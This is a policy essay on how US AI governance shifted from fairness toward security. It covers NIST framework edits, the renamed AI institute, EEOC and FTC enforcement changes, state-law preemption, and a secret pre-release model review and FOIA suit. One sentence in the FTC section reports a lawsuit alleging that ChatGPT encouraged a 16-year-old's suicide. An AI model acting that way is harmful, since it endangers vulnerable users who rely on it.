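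Oduro's best evidence comes from a workshop NIST held in November 2023 while setting up the institute. One proposed working group was called Society and Technology. Oduro asked NIST to have every group address civil society's concerns, because bias affects evaluation, red teaming and synthetic content alike. NIST did not, and the Society and Technology group became the Safety & Security group. This is one participant's account, and NIST kept "AI fairness" on its list of expertise. But if she is right, talk of safety and security was already crowding out social questions at NIST more than a year before Trump returned to office.

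### The risk framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation decides who is responsible for risks, works out whom a system could affect, tests it, and acts on the results. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems, the last of which is "fair with their harmful biases managed". NIST also warns that AI systems without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes for individuals and communities".

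On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for making the United States dominant in AI. According to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Whoever drafted the instruction may have been thinking about this type of document in general more than about the framework itself.

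The instruction on diversity could do more damage, depending on how NIST reads it. The White House did not tell the agency to delete "fair" or "harmful biases". NIST could cut a few phrases about diversity and leave the seven characteristics alone, or it could treat any mention of equitable outcomes as a reference to equity. Suppose the welfare office from the first section uses the framework to decide what to check before it switches on its chatbot. Under the current version, its checks would include unfairness to disabled claimants. After a broad revision they might not, although the office would still have to obey the law on disability discrimination.

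NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, its website still described a revised version as "in progress", and the 2023 passages on bias were still in the framework. Meanwhile, the agency had started to add to the framework. It released a concept note in April 2026 for a new guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The administration removed other AI guidance much faster, including some for employers and consumers.

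### The consortium loses "safety"

The consortium kept its old name for a year longer than the institute did. In the Action Plan, the White House had already called it the "NIST AI Consortium" and asked it to find ways to measure AI that would "promote the development of AI". NIST adopted the name on 29 May 2026, saying that it reflected "newly expanded goals" and that the group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption.

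NIST's goals expanded in some ways and shrank in others. In 2023 it wanted measurements that would promote "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In a May 2026 notice, it wanted them to promote "the development and use of AI" (NIST, 2026). By October its invitation to new members mentioned only "the development of super intelligence".

The practical effect of this is hard to judge. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so outsiders can't tell how much fairness research its members did before 2025. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, much of the earlier work will continue. Members can't easily confirm or deny this, because the amended agreement allows them only one approved statement about the consortium and requires them to send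 any opinion article to NIST for clearance.

### Security or anti-"woke" politics?

The administration's explanations have little to do with security. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI because it "imposes radical left-wing ideas" on the technology. On the day the White House released the Action Plan, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and, as Michigan Public (2025) reported, told an audience in Washington that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". Nextgov/FCW's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that AI systems must reflect "truth and objectivity, not top down ideological bias".

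The layout of the Action Plan supports this reading. The instruction to revise the risk framework is in the part on innovation, under a heading about free speech and American values. Testing advanced models for national security risks is in a separate part on diplomacy and security, and nothing in that part depends on removing fairness from NIST's documents.

Lutnick presented the new centre as a correction to the misuse of security. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that those standards would no longer limit innovators, but in the same statement he made national security CAISI's main concern. He seems to have objected to rules that officials defended on security grounds, rather than to security itself. Still, he can hardly have been using security as an excuse to drop fairness if he thought it was already overused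 as an excuse.

The order on "woke AI" also contains the most dramatic language in this episode, describing diversity, equity and inclusion, among other ideas, as "an existential threat to reliable AI". That is close to a securitizing move, although the threat here is a set of social policies rather than an enemy or a weapon. But the measure that followed was fairly ordinary politics, a rule about which companies may sell chatbots to the government.

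The administration was still interested in political bias. It wanted suppliers to prove that their models had no political slant, and it told CAISI to examine Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursued "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". But researchers on AI fairness mostly study discrimination, and a model that scores women's loan applications too low may never express a political opinion. NIST could have measured both kinds of bias without giving up either.

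Critics accused the White House of doing what it claimed to oppose. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* likened the framework edits and the purchasing rules, taken together, to top-down censorship. EFF objected that the plan also targeted measures to reduce racist and sexist output, a problem developers had struggled with for over a decade. Both objections would apply just as well if CAISI had never taken up security issues such as chemical weapons.

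Hostility to "woke" ideas doesn't explain everything NIST removed, because safety, red teaming and research on how people work with AI are not obviously left-wing subjects. A dislike of regulation probably explains more of these cuts. An administration that thought "safety" was a pretext for regulation had a reason to delete the word, whatever its views on race or gender. Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit in February 2025, and Lutnick gave CAISI the job of opposing foreign rules.

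Oduro made a different argument about security. She wrote that governments were now concentrating on harms that threaten the nation state, and that bias and discrimination "are not threats, in their eyes, to the nation". Britain is good evidence for this, because its Labour government also excluded bias when it adopted a security remit, even though it was not campaigning against "woke AI". A narrow security remit can therefore exclude fairness without a culture war. In the United States, though, the culture war led to the removals first, and the critics are wrong if they treat the security turn as the main cause.

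### What remains, and what could return

NIST still does some work relevant to fairness. One of the consortium's six new task groups is building a toolkit for ARIA, a NIST programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI. Another is writing templates for documenting datasets and models, which could help a buyer see whom the training data left out. In August 2026 the agency also published a draft method for organisations designing their own AI tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital could use this method to check whether a diagnostic model works equally well for men and women, but the hospital itself would have to decide to include that check.

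Only one of the six groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), has "bias" in its name. It is a joint effort with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and is meant to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. NIST lists the project's concerns as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, poor reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but not discrimination. The list includes misinformation even though the White House had told NIST to remove that word from the risk framework.

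The former AI Safety Institute has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it in the words of the June 2025 remit, and the recent publications NIST lists for it fit that remit closely. They include draft guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a user could already do, and advice on handling incidents while training and testing models. Another publication concerns GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026.

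In October 2026 the centre's partner Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published a chemistry test called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as 600 questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tried it on about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The best scored about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

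This work is useful, and it shows that fairness tests would be feasible. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale knew how to build the tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could do the same "across any domains that they care about". Officials could ask for 600 job applications or benefit claims instead of chemistry questions if their remit allowed it, since the technical skill is already available.

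Critics fear that a security remit will make the loss of fairness permanent, which is too strong for now because Lutnick created CAISI's remit with a press release and a later commerce secretary could replace it with another. But the remit is likely to last longer than the campaign against "woke AI". A new administration that wanted to show it had dropped the campaign could quickly restore "AI fairness" to a list. It might still leave the centre as it was, because the staff would be chemists and cybersecurity specialists by then, and because a politician of either party could respectably answer that fairness isn't the centre's job, as Peter Kyle more or less did in Britain.

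Congress could make the change harder to undo. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) produced the text of a bill that would require the commerce secretary to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and would list the centre's activities in law. If such a bill passed and listed only security activities, a future secretary might have to ask Congress before having the centre test models for discrimination.

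## Did the security turn cost workers and consumers protection?

American workers lost some federal protection against harmful uses of AI after January 2025, and consumers lost a little. Security arguments contributed less to this than critics of the security turn tend to suggest. The British and American AI institutes never had the power to protect workers or consumers. The US agencies that did have that power changed course mainly because the Trump administration disliked regulation and wanted to end one legal theory of discrimination. Security arguments mattered more in the campaign to override state AI laws.

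### What the institutes could do

In its 2023 founding paper, the UK government said that its institute "is not a regulator". The institute would neither certify models as safe nor decide whether companies could release them. Jobs and pay were not among the four areas for early testing, and the paper mentioned labour markets only in the minister's foreword. The nearest thing to a consumer role was a suggestion that the institute might help set up a way for the public to report harms from AI systems. If anything, the institute paid more attention to labour after it was renamed, when it said it would monitor the labour market.

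The American institute had no more power than the British one. Its parent agency, NIST, didn't inspect workplaces, hear complaints or fine anyone.

An American with a complaint about an AI system had to take it elsewhere. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the laws against discrimination at work, the Department of Labor enforces those on pay and leave, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles unfair or deceptive business practices. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order had told federal agencies to use their powers against AI harms, including discrimination. The charge that workers and consumers lost protection therefore depends on what those three agencies did next.

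### What workers lost

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new one, which committed the government to American dominance in AI and told agencies to review whatever they had done under the old order. The EEOC took down its AI documents the following Monday, as Cullen (2025), in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, reported. The law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists what disappeared:

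- From the EEOC: advice on checking whether hiring tools disadvantage protected groups, advice on tools that wrongly screen out disabled applicants, and a fact sheet on wearable devices that track a worker's location, heart rate or fatigue.
- From the Department of Labor: a bulletin on how employers' use of AI can break the laws on pay, family leave and lie detectors, a guide to best practice that included principles for workers' well-being, and advice for federal contractors on equal opportunity.

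The EEOC's main AI page was still missing when the National Law Review checked in March 2026. None of this changed anyone's legal rights. Pauline Kim, a law professor, told TechTarget that the EEOC had simply been trying to help employers understand how existing law applied to AI. Employers that want to obey the law now have less help, and workers are less likely to find out when an employer's use of software breaks it.

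National security was one of three purposes of Trump's January order, alongside human flourishing and economic competitiveness. But the White House's main complaint was that Biden's approach restricted companies too much and harmed innovation. Advice about heart-rate monitors has no obvious connection to competition with China, so general deregulation better explains these removals.

The more serious loss came later in 2025. Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, and the tool marks down anyone with a gap in their employment history. Women are more likely to have taken time off to raise children, so the chain rejects more of them without intending to. US law has long treated this effect, called disparate impact, as discrimination regardless of the employer's intent, unless the employer can justify the practice. In Carrier Management (2025), Bradford Kelley, an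 employment lawyer who used to advise a Republican member of the EEOC, said that discrimination by AI systems is more likely to take this form.

In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which allege unintentional discrimination. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), the EEOC instructed its staff in an internal memo that September to close, by the end of the month, nearly every pending complaint that rested only on such claims.

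If the supermarket's rejected applicant had complained to the EEOC, she would have received a letter allowing her to sue within 90 days. To win, she would need to show a pattern across thousands of decisions, using the chain's records, which she doesn't have. The EEOC had statisticians and labour economists who could do that kind of analysis, but it has since eliminated many of their jobs, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). A worker with a strong case may still find a lawyer, and one plaintiff has challenged the closures in court, but many people will probably give up.

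Security arguments had no visible part in this policy. The EEOC memo, which MarketBeat quotes, cites Trump's view that disparate impact is a "key tool" of a "pernicious movement" that puts "racial balancing" above merit. The policy covers every kind of employment practice, including height requirements and written exams that have nothing to do with AI. It would have hurt the supermarket applicant just as much even if both AI institutes had kept their names and remits.

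### What happened at the Federal Trade Commission

Consumers lost the protection of one AI settlement. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of helping subscribers produce fake reviews. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service that generates reviews. The FTC cancelled the settlement in December 2025, saying that the original complaint had failed to meet the law's requirements and that the ban placed an undue burden on AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the cancellation was the agency's first action under the AI Action Plan, in which the White House had told it to review its past orders.

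The return of Rytr's fake-review generator is only weakly linked to rivalry with China. The link rests on the title of the White House's Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* points out that both Republican commissioners had dissented from the settlement in 2024, before there was an Action Plan. A Republican commission would probably have cancelled it anyway. Trump had also removed the two Democratic commissioners, so nobody was left to vote against cancelling it.

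In other cases the FTC has continued to police AI. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they had lied to customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". Congress has also given the agency a new law to enforce, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, posted without the subject's consent. In testimony to the Senate, the FTC (2026) described its preparations for enforcement.

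The agency has also looked into companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots and how they limit children's use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). The seven included OpenAI, Meta, Google and the maker of Character.AI. A few weeks earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16, had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to do so.

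The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency had to consider the effects on children while making sure that the United States "maintains its role as a global leader", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). Ferguson still sent the orders, so his statement is weak evidence for critics who might argue that the race with China now intrudes even on child safety. A better objection is that the orders only required the companies to provide information, not to change their products.

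The FTC went further a year later. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, and sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency planned to make top executives testify.

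*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The FTC has no general power over dangerous AI, but it may count as deception if a company tells customers that its product is safe and private while its own records show otherwise. That is presumably why investigators want the advertising as well as the incident reports. In this case, worry about security seems to have led a regulator to pay more attention to consumers, though the investigation has not found wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

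### The argument of "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

The consumer group Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* accused the White House of putting "corporate interests and geopolitical posturing" above the public's safety. Those are two different causes, and a government could be moved by either one alone. The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, explains how they might be connected. The argument has four steps:

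1. Politicians and companies describe AI as a race between the United States and China, and equate leading that race with national security.
2. They assume that rules slow developers down. Any rule, however useful at home, then appears to help China.
3. Questions that legislators could reasonably settle in several ways turn into "binary questions of national survival". Leniency becomes the only patriotic answer, and its supporters no longer have to show that it is the better policy.
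4. Rival governments reason in the same way. Each gives up its safeguards to keep pace with the others, and all of them end up less safe.

The third step closely resembles securitization, with defeat in the race as the threat to existence.

Abiri then disputes the assumptions behind the race. Abiri argues that a lead in AI doesn't last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Rules may also cost less than companies fear, although much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. Finally, Abiri argues that deregulation would itself damage security by making disinformation and biological weapons easier to produce.

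These replies help someone who wants mandatory tests for dangerous models more than someone who wants fair treatment at work. Abiri deliberately accepts the deregulators' standard of judging a rule only by its effect on national security. By that standard, a rule against software that underpays warehouse staff is hard to justify, since underpaying them doesn't help China. A simpler defence is that such a rule binds employers and would barely slow the companies building frontier models. So the second step of the argument fails for most labour and consumer law, whatever one thinks about China.

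### What the companies asked for

Abiri's evidence about the companies comes largely from the advice they sent the White House in March 2025, when it was preparing the Action Plan. OpenAI's submission supports Abiri's argument best. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, listed state AI laws among China's strategic advantages, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He wrote that such laws might "hinder our economic competitiveness and undermine our national security".

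Lehane proposed that companies voluntarily share what they knew about their models with the government in return for relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures. That relief would have been broad, since many of the bills dealt with subjects such as hiring. OpenAI used all the bills to show how bad the problem was, but the legal protection Lehane requested covered only state rules on "frontier model security". His example was a vetoed California bill on catastrophic risks.

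Lehane also suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. The institute would compare American models with those of adversaries, check foreign ones for back doors, and set standards for national security risks. Three months later, Howard Lutnick gave CAISI tasks very similar to those the industry had requested, though this doesn't prove that officials copied the list. The companies did not get the override of state laws they wanted in return, because only Congress could grant it.

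Google also asked for an override of state rules for frontier models. Its submission, as quoted by TechTarget, sought to prevent "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Google wrote in a later paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, that chatbots raise "social and consumer safety issues distinct from the national security issues" of the most advanced models. It still opposed new federal rules that would duplicate existing law, but by its own account, security is not a reason to leave chatbot users unprotected.

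Abiri treats Anthropic as part of the same pattern, but the evidence for this is weaker. The article quotes the company's call to "eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" as an example of linking rivalry with China to regulatory relief. The original sentence continues "at the federal agencies" (Anthropic, 2025), and the passage is about how quickly the government buys AI for its own staff, not about rules that protect the public from AI companies. Anthropic also used security as an argument for regulation in the same document, which asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and said that developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security.

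### The attempts to override state laws

State laws matter more now that federal agencies do less. Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to forbid employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination, such as rejecting applicants from certain ZIP codes. Applicants there could bring the kind of claim that the EEOC has stopped pursuing. Colorado went further in 2024. Its act, as passed, required employers and developers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required employers to assess their systems every year.

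California, New York and Connecticut have laws on companion chatbots. California's lets users sue without waiting for a regulator, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). State officials have also gone to court. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

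Congress came close to suspending many such laws in 2025. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI in a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China, and Senator Ted Cruz argued against burdening developers with "European-style regulations". This is the clearest case of a security argument threatening protection for workers and consumers, because a moratorium meant to help frontier companies compete with China would also have stopped states from regulating a supermarket's hiring tool.

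The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That counts against the third step of Abiri's argument, since legislators heard the security case and still treated the matter as open to debate and a vote. The vote may not show that they rejected the security case, however. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning research organisation, blames the defeat on bad drafting and the difficulty of fitting the measure into the Senate's budget rules. It also argues that the largest technology companies wanted clear rules but also hoped to help shape a more permissive legal environment.

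On 11 December 2025 Trump tried again with an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order tied American leadership in AI to national security and directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by himself, so the order also called for proposals for a federal statute.

The details of the order have less to do with security. Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that it might force models to give false answers, and he exempted state child-safety laws from the proposed statute. If state rules endangered the country by slowing developers down, it would be hard to justify exempting child-safety rules, which can also slow them down. The choice of which laws to target and which to exempt reflects political sympathy much more than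 risk.

The FTC took up the complaint about Colorado. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which AI companies might be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's outputs for ideological reasons and don't disclose it. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the agency warned that companies risked doing this if they "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's. A firm whose hiring model marked down women could then face a federal penalty for correcting the model and a state penalty for leaving it alone. The statement was a proposal, and disclosure might solve the problem. But the FTC, citing concern about ideology, was preparing to use consumer protection law against a law that protects workers.

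National security is a respectable argument for letting federal law override some state AI laws. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous in every state, and only the federal government has the classified knowledge to test for this properly. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told a House hearing in 2025 that regulating frontier models is a federal responsibility because of the threats to national security. Fifty different state rules on such tests might be worse than one good federal rule.

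It is hard to draft a clause that overrides those rules and nothing else. Anthropic found this in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

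The new wording matters more to workers and consumers than anything else in the bill. If the clause covers only state rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models, Illinois can keep protecting job applicants and California can keep letting chatbot users sue. If it covers state laws on "artificial intelligence" in general, Congress could remove those protections in a bill about catastrophes, perhaps without debating them.

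## Has treating AI as a security matter made government more secret?

Treating AI as a security matter has made the United States government more secretive, at least about the most capable models. Since August 2026 the federal government has had a framework for reviewing these models before release, which it has shown to leading AI companies but refuses to show to the public. Britain has changed much less. Officials have good reasons to keep some discoveries about AI secret, as the cryptography findings of December 2026 show, but they can do that and still publish the rules they use to judge companies.

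### How the American reviews work

Donald Trump signed the order behind the reviews on 2 June 2026. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), they work as follows:

1. Government agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which means roughly how good it is at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and electronic spying agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
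3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, a site that collects such articles, officials had earlier considered a 90-day review. The firm also warns that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

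The agencies finished the framework, the document that turns the order into a procedure, by their deadline at the start of August. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a leak. As Curi reported, the framework excludes open models and covers closed models, which users cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

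An intelligence agency therefore has the main say over which models need a review. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security also helped design the scheme, though *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the NSA as leading the group. These agencies needed only to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, even though Commerce had made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in government.

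CAISI's remit is unclassified testing, but it chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), through which it works with agencies that do classified tests. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They share equipment and expertise, and run joint tests for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military risks. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The executive order doesn't mention TRAINS, so the public can't tell whether the taskforce carries out the new reviews or works separately from them.

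TRAINS dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden was president and CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. The intelligence agencies were already helping to test AI models before the institute dropped "safety" from its name, so the critics can't blame that part of the secrecy on the renaming.

The rules themselves did become more secret. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a national defence law, so Biden's officials also treated these models as a security matter, but they published the threshold. Trump's officials classified theirs, and his order cites no particular law as its basis. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because a number of operations reveals nothing sensitive, while a threshold for hacking skill might reveal what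 the NSA can detect. But that explains only why the threshold is secret, and the administration has withheld the whole framework.

### The export controls of June 2026

The government soon showed how much power it had over AI releases without any framework. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sent Anthropic a directive about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by an American non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended public access to both models worldwide. The government had never used this power to control access to an AI model.

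Export controls normally restrict what a company can supply to foreigners. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to separate its foreign users from its American ones, so the controls also cut off customers in the United States. Officials first let the company restore Mythos 5 for trusted partners, whom they didn't name. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day.

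The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its model GPT-5.6. Until then, the two companies had chosen their own early users, mostly through programmes that gave selected organisations a head start in fixing security flaws. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, says officials were taking over this choice. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. That may be legally correct, but a company that has seen a competitor lose two products in ninety minutes has a strong reason to wait until officials seem satisfied.

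Few people in this debate think the government should have no say. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which discusses a White House request to Anthropic about Mythos, argues that companies shouldn't decide alone what happens to capabilities that affect national security. It objects that the White House had no specific legal authority and no concrete thresholds. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

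Others suspected a political motive. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic", according to the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026). Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier that year, which made the suspicion understandable but did not prove it. If the government had published a threshold, officials could have answered Thierer by showing that the two models had crossed it and that competing models had not. Secret criteria make it hard to show whether a decision was fair.

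### What outsiders can't find out

Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, calls the American arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". The questions he raises are elementary ones for any licensing system:

- Which models does the framework cover?
- Who has been allowed to read it?
- Does it stop companies from sharing their models with foreign governments?

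Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government didn't respond. The question matters a good deal to Britain, because its institute depends on companies' willingness to let it test models before release.

Smaller American companies have a more immediate problem. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those that saw the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, and that much of the industry was left guessing. Suppose a small company has built a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws, and a hospital chain wants to start using it next month. The company can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it can't read the definition beforehand and plan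 for a delay, and it can't check that officials treated a larger competitor the same way.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute pointed out that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, and governments were then using them, "we wouldn't know". This is a stronger objection than the usual one, that secrecy breeds distrust, because a review meant to protect the public from a model also gives the government early access to it, and outsiders can't check what officials do with it.

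On 9 September 2026 more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked Trump to publish the framework. Semafor reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. Their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) thanked the administration for its work on AI and asked it to develop the framework openly. The signatories said the government had a "fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews, but they did not ask for the tests themselves.

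A columnist at Semafor agreed that secret reviews don't inspire confidence, and noted that nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars. But the columnist doubted that officials were hiding much, because the government was still working out how to evaluate these models. The leaked framework's lack of clear definitions fits that explanation. Unfinished methods are a less sinister reason for secrecy than favouritism, but they are also a reason to publish, since outside researchers could help fill the gaps.

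### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies unless an exemption applies. On 7 August it sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the export-control bureau. On 1 September it sued all four in the federal district court in Washington.

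The group's legal claims were that the agencies had failed to handle its requests quickly, as the law requires in urgent cases, and had failed to hand over records. It argued that the matter was urgent because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so officials might apply the secret rules several times before an ordinary lawsuit ended. Congress also had to decide soon whether to renew the legal protections behind GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which companies share information about software flaws. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) adds that the administration had retaliated against AI companies before, and so hadn't earned the public's blind trust.

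The group limited its request to the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms on which they took part and the legal authority for the arrangement. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold for covered models.

Its first result was 132 pages from the science office, almost entirely blacked out. Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still refused to produce the key documents.

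That refusal came on 30 October, in a letter covering all four agencies. They had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and said that they couldn't release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice and deliberation |
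| A May 2026 draft of the executive order, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberation |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The index only partly supports the critics' claim that the government withheld the information because of the security label. The government withheld the draft order, the record it connected with the legal basis for the reviews, under privileges that any administration could use for a draft on any subject. It made no national security claim for that record. It withheld the names of the trusted partners partly for commercial reasons, because the names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

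The framework is the critics' best example, although the security claim came late. The national security exemption protects only information that the government has properly classified. In August, a White House official defended the decision not to publish the framework by saying that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). By the end of October, the government was telling Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the framework in between, which American rules allow under certain conditions. If they did, the administration decided to keep it from the public before finding a security reason to do so.

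The administration is secretive about much else. Reason's *Trump promised transparency. His administration keeps finding new ways to hide records* (2026) accuses it of steadily weakening the Freedom of Information Act, and it might also have withheld a seven-page framework on a subject unrelated to security, such as farm subsidies. But the security label helps it in court, because American judges are usually reluctant to overrule officials about what would damage national security. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims.

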